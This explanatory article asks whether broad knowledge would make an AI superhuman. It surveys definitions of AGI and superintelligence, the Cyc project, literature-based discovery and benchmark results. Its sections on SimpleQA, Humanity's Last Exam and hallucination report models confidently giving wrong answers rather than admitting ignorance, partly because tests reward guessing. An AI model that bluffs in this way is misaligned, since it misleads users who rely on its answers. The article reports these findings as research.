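# Would mastering all human knowledge make an AI superhuman, and how far apart are human-level and superhuman AI?

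## What do "all human knowledge", "human level" and "superhuman" mean?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Researchers describe a program that beats every human at just one task, such as chess, as "narrow" AI, or as superhuman at that task. Such programs have existed for decades, but they are neither AGI nor ASI.

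Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to place in this scheme. They learn from text that includes much of the public internet, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Suppose such a model worked at expert level in law, medicine, organic chemistry and every other field. No human could match its range, although in each field some people would still do better work. Whether it would count as superhuman is partly an empirical question, but it also depends partly on how the word is defined, and writers on AI use it in incompatible ways.

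### Knowledge, skill and power

"All human knowledge" usually means recorded knowledge, which is what people have put into text, data, code, images or another lasting form. People also have tacit knowledge, which is what they can do or judge but haven't written down, often because they couldn't. A practised baker can tell by touch when dough has been kneaded enough, but a recipe gives only weights and times, so a system could absorb every cookbook in print and still lack part of what bakers know.

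Having a fact also differs from being able to use it. Plenty of people can recite the formula for compound interest and still sign a bad loan because they don't notice that the formula applies. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, overlooked both distinctions when they advised against giving an AGI more than 10 gigabytes of storage. They argued that an AGI with that much storage could keep a copy of Wikipedia, and that direct access to all human knowledge would make it "qualitatively superintelligent". But Wikipedia is a small part of recorded knowledge and holds very little tacit knowledge, and a phone can store it without becoming superintelligent. Their argument works only for a system that can already reason well about whatever it looks up, and much of that system's ability would come from its reasoning.

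Breadth is the number of fields in which a system performs at a given level, and depth is how well it performs in any one field. For example, a family doctor treats hundreds of complaints competently, while a heart surgeon treats a few extremely well. AI systems are often far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, which researchers call jaggedness.

Capability is what a system can do on a task when given the chance. Practical power is the ability to change outcomes in the world, which also takes resources, access, time and other people's cooperation. A gifted architect, for example, can't build anything without a client, a site and a permit. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that definitions of AGI should rest on capability alone. On their view, a system that demonstrably could do a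 job qualifies even if law or custom keeps it from doing so. They add that ordinary use can fall short of capability. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 at expert level because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but thought many users would get worse results because they did not know how to phrase their requests.

### How a language model is made

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they have a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of mostly human-made text. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the guess with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. The network comes to store facts without anyone entering them by hand, because storing a boiling point or date of birth improves its predictions.

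Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, and a scoring procedure rates the attempt, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running code. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a way to tell better attempts from worse ones, but not a human solution to copy.

A trained model can also spend extra computation on each answer. It may write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, or produce many candidate answers from which it or another program selects one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, calls this test-time scaling and notes that it can extend a model's capabilities beyond those it gained in training. The same model may fail a problem on a small computation budget and solve it on a large one, so a statement about what a model can do is incomplete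 without the budget.

### Better than which humans?

"Human level" means performance equal to a stated human reference, so the standard depends on which reference is used. Four are common: the median adult, a trained expert, the best individual, and a large group of experts. Philosophers have doubts about the idea of a human level, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls it a shifting and vague standard.

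Most adults play chess badly or not at all, so a cheap home-computer program of the 1980s was superhuman compared with the median adult, though a chess master would have beaten it easily. IBM's Deep Blue was stronger than nearly every master alive and in 1997 won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by a single point. Even so, Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue one level below superhuman, among systems that match the top one per cent of skilled people. They keep the highest level for later programs such as Stockfish, which no human can match. Comparing an AI with a large group of experts instead of one expert raises the standard very little in chess, since the group's best plan may be to let its strongest member play. The standard rises enormously for designing an airliner, which no individual could do alone.

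Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, has defined it by more than one standard. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) use the best human brains as the comparison. The 2014 book, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It also identifies two levels, parity with a human baseline and parity with all of humanity combined, and uses the term "strong superintelligence" only for a level well above the second.

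Definitions of "AGI" vary just as much. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that outperforms humans in most economically valuable work. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves full AGI for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks, on its own, at or beyond expert level. Genewein and colleagues mean a system at about the human median on most cognitive tasks. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) drops the term for this reason and recommends tracking specific dangerous capabilities instead. It still uses "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks.

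### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions of AGI and replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance (depth) and the other is generality (breadth). The examples date from 2023, so the last column describes chatbots that are now several generations old.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
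| 0: No AI | none | calculator | online marketplace where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based program | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
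| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none in 2023; this would be ASI |

From level 2 upward, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. This makes the scale stricter than it looks. The median adult cannot read a chest X-ray, so a system that reads them is compared with trained clinicians. Genewein and colleagues equate their median-human AGI with level 2, "Competent AGI". The two standards are the same for everyday tasks, but level 2 is much higher for specialised work.

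A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, though it may perform much better on some of them. It must be able to learn new skills, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use, but it does not have to perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to specify how many tasks count as "most". They expect a very high percentage, though probably below 100, because individual people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They describe what a good test would contain but do not supply one, so placing a general system on the grid requires judgement.

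A bigger limitation for a question about breadth is that the grid has only two levels of it, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes a graded scale whose upper steps include successful operation across the majority of human cognitive domains. Such a scale would separate a system that covers ten professions from one that covers a thousand, which the grid puts in the same column.

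### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as quoted by Trazzi and Yampolskiy. The simplest case would be a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. According to the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a copy running at ten thousand times normal speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

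A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. Adding members or organising them better improves it, and it does best on work that can be split into parallel parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives looking up a fact on the internet as an example of work that doesn't split well. A person who worked ten times faster would find the fact ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one.

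A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at any speed, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, and so reach the same results.

This list leaves out breadth. Trazzi and Yampolskiy counted access to all human knowledge as a kind of quality, but a system with every specialist's training has at least as much in common with the collective form, because it resembles a very large staff of specialists who never need to explain anything to one another.

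### The bar in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues deliberately set a high bar for ASI, though the bar for Bostrom's "strong superintelligence" is higher still. Their ASI outperforms large collectives of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

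The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010 because human performance rises with better tools. A group with unlimited tools could in principle build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever outperform "humans". Genewein and colleagues also consider another definition, on which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the result. They reject this definition because it might raise the bar much further, and because it could lead people to conclude, mistakenly, that humans would have no further role.

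They do not try to fix the exact points at which AGI and ASI begin, since they regard intelligence as a continuum. Their model for this is the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure from 2007 that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose. For an agent π the score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where μ runs over all computable environments, V is the reward that the agent can expect in each, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so that simpler environments weigh more. Nobody can compute the score exactly. It does show that an average over tasks rewards breadth: an agent can raise its total by becoming adequate at many new things without becoming the best at any.

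Genewein and colleagues also consider a system that performs at human-expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks. This is the all-round expert of the opening example. They write that it "would arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence", somewhere between AGI and ASI as they use the terms. For Morris and colleagues it is an Expert AGI, two levels below superhuman, because their scale compares the system on each task with people who have that particular skill. Bostrom's phrase about exceeding humans in virtually all domains can be read either way. Nobody is an expert in more than a few fields, so the system is far better than any one person in nearly every field, and it counts as superintelligent if the comparison is with individuals. It does not count if the comparison is with the specialists in each field, because some of them are better than the system.

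The AI would do even worse against a large group, at least in theory, because a group can contain an expert for every field. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) also concludes, by a different argument, that an AI combining all human abilities would on average outperform any one person, but perhaps not humanity taken as a single agent. However, a group has to find its experts and get them to understand one another, while a single AI can apply its knowledge of every field to a problem at once.

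## Why might knowing everything people have written make a system superhuman?

One researcher may study what a certain food does to the blood, while another studies a disease that involves the same changes in the blood. If they never read each other's work, neither will notice that the food might treat the disease. A system that has read both literatures could notice it. The argument that breadth leads to superhuman ability generalises from cases like this:

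1. Each person masters only a tiny part of recorded knowledge.
2. Some useful results come from combining parts that no one person holds.
3. A system that holds all the parts at expert level can find those combinations.
4. So a system with expert breadth can produce results that no human could, which makes it superhuman.

A single person knows little but can consult colleagues and libraries. A biologist who is weak in statistics, for example, can ask a statistician. If such help filled every gap, a system with broad knowledge would save time without discovering anything new. The argument that broad knowledge makes a system superhuman therefore depends on there being gaps that teamwork and searching don't fill.

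It also needs valuable combinations that nobody has made yet, and both parts of each have to be recorded knowledge, not tacit knowledge.

Finding the combinations is the hardest part. A system may hold a fact only in the sense that it answers correctly when asked. To discover something, it must bring two facts together when nobody has asked about either, see that they fit, and reject the many other pairs that look promising but yield nothing useful.

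Even if all this holds, the system would be superhuman at connecting distant fields, but not necessarily at the work of any one field.

### Lenat and Feigenbaum's programme

The American computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made an early version of the argument in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), when computers held very little knowledge. They proposed that a program does difficult work well mainly because of what it knows about that particular work, and they called this the knowledge principle. Many of their colleagues had expected good performance to come from general methods of reasoning.

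Their best evidence was Dendral, a program begun in the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound with the formula C20H43N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut the number to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum brought it down to 1,284,792, and basic chemical principles to 1,074,648. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance left one structure.

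Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that adding facts about a single field would eventually stop helping much. In their account, a program needs some minimum of knowledge even to state a problem. After that, each new fact helps more than the last until the program matches an ordinary practitioner. The gains then shrink, and beyond the level of the best experts, another fact about the field is worth very little.

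Lenat and Feigenbaum had higher hopes for knowledge from outside a program's own field. The "expert systems" of the 1980s were programs made of hand-written if-then rules, and many performed competently with no more than 1,000 rules. But they failed absurdly just outside their speciality. A program for diagnosing skin disease might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit, by contrast, can use general electronics, think of the current as water and look for a leak, or just shake the device. The breadth hypothesis was that intelligent behaviour in new situations often depends on such general knowledge, or on analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum called it a hypothesis rather than a principle because they had less hard evidence for it.

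They planned three stages of research. People would first enter a large, broad base of knowledge by hand. Once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading. Reading would stop helping at the frontier of human knowledge, and from there the program would have to learn by doing research. They expected discovery to get faster as a program knew more, but they thought researchers could only learn whether it would keep getting faster past the frontier by building a program that got there.

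### What became of Cyc

Lenat had already started on the first stage. His project, Cyc, began in 1984, and its staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking less for the stated facts than for what the writer assumed every reader knew. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers know that the head is the horse's, and if "head" is changed to "roof", they know that the roof is the barn's. Cyc's staff would therefore record that animals have heads and barns have roofs, in a formal logical language from which a computer can draw conclusions.

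In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a useful version of Cyc would need fewer than a million entries, 200 person-years of work, $50 million and about a decade. They thought another decade of reading might then bring the system to human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. By the mid-1990s the staff had put in about 100 person-years and had a scheme of roughly 100,000 general concepts, according to Lenat's article *CYC* (1995). Lenat still defended starting by hand because, he wrote that year, "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". By 2023 the work had taken 2,000 person-years, ten times the estimate, and Cyc held tens of millions of hand-written statements.

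Businesses did find uses for Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would type a request in ordinary English and Cyc would find suitable patients for a clinical study and give the reasons for each choice. But Cyc never made the promised move from hand-coded knowledge to learning on its own. Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system had general intelligence. Some researchers still want something like it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource as a continuing goal in the field.

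Cyc was a poor test of whether expert knowledge of many fields produces discoveries, because it never held such knowledge. Its staff concentrated on common sense and left most specific facts for the program to look up elsewhere. Its history is still a warning that combining knowledge can be difficult. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum supposed that once the knowledge was in place, no sophisticated new method of reasoning would be needed. Cyc had a general theorem prover, a procedure that could in principle combine any of its statements, but the prover was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. The team switched it off around 2013, and Cyc then relied entirely on specialised reasoning programs, each for one kind of problem, such as balancing a chemical equation. By 2023 it had more than 1,100 of them.

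Researchers disagreed about what limited Lenat's earlier program Eurisko, which searched for new rules of thumb. Lenat blamed how little it knew at the start. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a huge number of possibilities. The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own theory, which Hanson found quite plausible. If Lenat was right, more knowledge should eventually lead to discoveries, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that a system could read everything and still search badly.

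### Hinton's version of the argument

Language models learn from text instead of relying on hand-coded knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued that they know far more than any person. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his lectures, quotes his claim that GPT-4 "knows thousands of times more than any person". GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is now several generations old. Hinton's figure is an impression, since there is no agreed way to count what a person knows, but it is plausible if it refers to the number of facts a model can answer questions about.

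In interviews, Hinton has also argued that a model's knowledge is likely to be connected. A large model has far fewer adjustable numbers than a brain has connections between its cells, yet it stores many more facts. To fit them in, he argues, the model has to learn what different facts have in common and store the shared part once. He often describes asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and it answered that both involve chain reactions. A compost heap makes heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb makes neutrons faster as it has more of them, though on very different scales of time and energy. Hinton infers that such models must have picked up many analogies that no person has noticed.

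The compost heap example supports only part of this claim. A physics teacher may have made the same comparison somewhere in GPT-4's training data. Hinton also told the model which two things to compare, while someone making a discovery has to choose them without help.

### Why individual scientists cover less

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones gives evidence that specialists are getting narrower. He argues that as knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Young researchers can respond by studying longer or choosing a smaller area, and those who choose a smaller area need more collaborators.

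Jones looked for these effects in a large set of American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at first patent rose by more than half a year per decade. Inventors became less likely to move between technical fields, and the average team grew by roughly a sixth per decade. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more prior knowledge. Cheaper communication may explain some of the growth in teams, but it doesn't explain why inventors started later.

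Larger teams make up for some of the narrowing. But people don't recruit partners from fields they don't know are relevant, so teams work best when someone already knows which expertise is missing, such as an engineer who knows the project needs a metallurgist.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known demonstration that published findings can fit together without anyone noticing. He called the unnoticed results "undiscovered public knowledge", and his 1986 article *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* worked through a medical case.

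In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up, turning the skin white and numb. One group of medical articles reported that patients tended to have unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily, and vessels that constricted too readily. A separate group, on diet, reported that fish oil made blood less thick, platelets less likely to clump, and vessels less reactive. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. The findings were already published, but the two groups of articles rarely cited each other, and he found no article that drew this conclusion.

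DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) then reported a clinical test, *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon*. They gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks, without telling them which, and timed how long the patients could bear cold before an attack began. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Only patients with the primary form of the condition, which is not caused by another disease, benefited. Among these patients, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil.

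The trial was small, but its result makes it hard to deny that people have missed useful combinations of published findings. It is much weaker evidence of how common they are, because Swanson published a successful example and nobody knows how many similar chains of reasoning would have failed in a trial. Swanson also had no medical training and worked alone from a library, so this discovery did not require expert knowledge of many fields.

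### Do unusual combinations lead to better science?

Larger studies have looked for a pattern across whole fields. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers. They compared how often each pair of journals appeared together in papers' reference lists with how often the pair would appear together by chance. They then gave each paper two scores, one for how conventional its typical pairs were and one for how unusual its most unusual pairs were. They counted a paper as a "hit" if it was in the top 5 per cent by citations over eight years.

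Papers that were mostly conventional but included some very unusual pairs became hits about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for papers with neither feature. Papers with unusual pairs but no conventional base became hits about 5 per cent of the time, no better than average. This suggests that successful papers apply ideas from distant fields to problems that a field already understands well. Teams were 38 per cent more likely than lone authors to add unusual pairs to conventional work.

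In *Surprising Combinations of Research Contents and Contexts*, Shi and Evans (2023) used tens of millions of papers and patents to build a model that predicts which topics and which cited journals will appear together. They measured how much each new work departed from the prediction. The more surprising works were more likely to be among the most cited 10 per cent.

Surprise was most common when scientists from one field published a solution for readers in a distant one, and less common when individuals or teams had varied backgrounds. This counts against the argument from breadth, which assumes that someone must know both fields. An outsider often seems to bring a method, while the readers supply the knowledge needed to judge it.

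Both studies measure citations, which papers can attract for reasons other than being right. The studies also cover only published work. A researcher who spends two years on an unusual combination that fails may publish nothing, so the records make such combinations look safer than they are.

### How many combinations are there?

Suppose that recorded knowledge divides into 1,000 specialities. The number of pairs is

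$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

and the number of groups of three is

$$\frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{6} = 166{,}167{,}000$$

The world has several million researchers, so in principle each pair of specialities could have someone trained in both, but there aren't enough researchers to cover every group of three. Swanson joined a few particular findings rather than whole specialities, so for cases like his we should count findings. A million findings would make about 500 billion pairs. Lenat and Feigenbaum did a similar calculation in 1987, noting that a million entries could give a trillion one-step inferences, though they called this a clear oversimplification.

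These are counts of candidates, nearly all of them worthless. For instance, Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc could derive tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions in a few more. One of their examples is the number of thumbs that Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. That conclusion is almost certainly true, and it is new in the sense that nobody had entered it into Cyc, but nobody needed it.

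Useful combinations are rare, so a system has to be very good at judging them. Suppose that one pair of specialities in 10,000 contains a valuable result, or about 50 in all, and that a system can tell good pairs from bad ones 95 per cent of the time. It would pick out 47 or 48 of the good pairs, along with about 25,000 bad ones, so a scientist following its advice would have to try more than 500 proposals for each success. With the same breadth but 99.9 per cent accuracy, the system would reduce that to about 11.

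### Weitzman's model

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998) built this problem into a theory of economic growth in *Recombinant Growth*. He compared research to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. In his model, researchers combine existing ideas in pairs, some pairs prove useful after development, and those join the stock of ideas for the next round.

With 100 ideas, there are 4,950 pairs to try combining. If one in a hundred succeeds, the stock grows to about 150 ideas, which creates 6,225 new pairs. At the same success rate, the next round brings the stock to about 212 ideas, with 11,000 untried pairs, and the one after that to 324 ideas, with 30,000 untried pairs. Weitzman showed that growth of this kind eventually outpaces any fixed exponential rate. A society's research budget can't keep up, so in the long run growth is limited by how much effort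 goes into turning possible ideas into usable ones rather than by the number of possible ideas.

If Weitzman is right, there are already plenty of combinations to try, so broad knowledge would have to help a machine judge them as well as propose more. Sometimes it does. Dendral's rules removed more than 42 million wrong structures without a new experiment, and a system that knows many fields may likewise be able to reject a proposal in one field at once because it breaks a rule from another. Judging is also easier where a computer can check each candidate, as with the faster matrix-multiplication algorithms that Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results.

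Reading alone can rarely answer a medical question. Reading could not have settled whether fish oil would help people with Raynaud's syndrome, or shown for certain that the oil would help only those with the primary form. Lenat and Feigenbaum made the same point about cancer research, where each experiment takes months or years and its result determines which experiments are worth doing next.

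## How much do current AI systems know, and can they use what they know?

The argument from breadth depends on two assumptions, that a system has expert knowledge of every field and that it can connect two facts when nobody has asked about either. Researchers test the first assumption with exams. They test the second by teaching a model new facts and then asking questions that require those facts in a different form. Language models have done much better on the exams than on these questions, although writing out their reasoning or searching the web helps them considerably with the latter.

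### Exams written by specialists

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after an adjustment for errors found later. It reports that skilled people from other fields got only 34 per cent, even though they spent more than half an hour on average and could use the web freely.

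Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on it when the test came out. OpenAI had people with doctorates answer the same questions in 2024, and they averaged about 70 per cent. By November 2025 Google was reporting 91.9 per cent for its Gemini 3 Pro model. The human experts answered questions only in their own subject, whereas the models answered questions in all three subjects. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

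Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is much broader, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 end in a consonant sound, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Hebrew.

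Contributors could submit only questions that leading models had failed, which partly explains the low scores at launch. GPT-4o got 2.7 per cent and OpenAI's o1 got 8.0 per cent. The models were also overconfident, with their stated confidence typically more than 70 percentage points above their accuracy.

How well people do on the exam is less clear. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* puts human experts' scores at around 90 per cent in their own fields, but the main results in Phan and colleagues' paper include no human score. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and reported that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers.

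The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave models these questions without search or other tools:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

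These may not be the best current scores, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis's overall index. Still, the October models had more trouble with knowledge than with reasoning. Opus 5.5 did not correctly answer two in five of the knowledge questions. Probably no single person could match its score across so many subjects, but it had not mastered everything that specialists know.

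The questions are public, so some may be in the models' training data. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) adds that developers tune their models to do well on such tests, which it compares to cramming.

### Scores with and without tools

Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticises the official HLE leaderboard and many others for focusing on models working alone, without tools such as web search. Comparing a model with tools to one without can mislead if the models themselves differ. In February 2025, for example, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's search-using agent, deep research, scored 26.6 per cent on HLE, while earlier leaders got about 9 per cent. But deep research also ran on a stronger model, so search accounts for only part of the difference. Google's figures for Gemini 3 Pro give a cleaner comparison because they are for the same model,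 which scored 37.5 per cent alone and 45.8 per cent with search and code.

HLE makes search look less useful than it normally is. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers looked for questions that a model could answer only with search, checked them by hand, and removed any whose answers were easy to find online. Search helps far more with ordinary facts. SimpleQA, an OpenAI test from 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with one undisputed answer. GPT-4o got 38 per cent right from memory, while OpenAI reported 90 per cent for a version that could search.

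### Rare facts and invented answers

OpenAI's researchers built SimpleQA from questions that GPT-4 models often got wrong, so the test shows how a model responds when it lacks the knowledge to answer. GPT-4o declined to answer only 1 per cent of the questions and answered about 61 per cent incorrectly.

Newer models do better. The current version of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses nothing by declining to answer. When the test began in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best got 4.8. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 48 on a revised set of questions. That score means it got at most 74 per cent of the questions right and at most 26 per cent wrong, and both figures are lower if it declined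 any.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models get rare facts wrong. Someone's date of birth follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If a date appears only once in the training data, the model has little chance to learn it. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests give no credit for that answer, so they reward guessing.

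### Where the facts are

A language model consists of layers of calculation, with no separate list of facts. Each layer has two main parts. One moves information between words, and the other, the feed-forward block, transforms the information at each word.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave it the start of a sentence about a landmark, such as the Space Needle, which it normally completed with "Seattle". They then scrambled the numbers that represented the landmark's name, and the model no longer gave the right answer. Next, they restored the original numbers at one point in the network at a time to see where the answer came back. Restoring the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had a large effect, especially at the last word of the name. By changing the weights (the network's adjustable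 numbers) in one such block, the team could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the question.

Each weight contributes to many facts, so nobody can count the facts by inspecting the network. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured capacity by training small models on biographies of invented people. They generated the biographies at random, so they knew exactly how many bits of information these contained. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Models could store about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Adding a lot of junk text to the training data cut the capacity for rarely seen facts much further.

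John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is a better guide to how many facts a model can give when asked.

Meta's Llama 3 has a version with 70 billion parameters. At 2 bits each, it could store

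$$70 \times 10^{9} \times 2 = 140 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 17.5\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Specifying a date within a 200-year span takes about 16 bits, so Llama 3 could store almost 9 billion dates, ignoring the space needed for the names that go with them. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person remembers roughly a billion bits over a lifetime. If his rough figure is sound, Llama 3 could hold about 140 times as much as a person, and a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2,000 times as much. Hinton's claim that GPT-4 knew thousands of times more than anyone would then be at least the right order of magnitude for a very large model.

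Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word fragments, or some 60,000 gigabytes of text at four characters per fragment. That is over 3,000 times the model's estimated storage capacity, so it must lose much of the information in the text, especially facts that appear rarely.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can also say who directed the film. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could do the same. They trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented people that always put the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name for 96.7 per cent of descriptions. When asked for the description that went with a name, it scored close to zero and was no more likely to choose the correct answer than a random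 one.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is weaker evidence because the web has much more text that starts with the famous child.

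The likely cause is that models are trained to predict the next word. Training on a sentence that begins with Barrington's name changes what the model predicts after her name, but not necessarily what it predicts after the film's title. The problem disappears if the sentence is in the prompt, because the model can then use it directly.

This matters for discoveries like Swanson's. An article on diet might say that fish oil makes blood less thick. A model that learned the fact in that order could recall what fish oil does, but to find a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome it would need to recall the fact in reverse, starting from thick blood and getting to fish oil.

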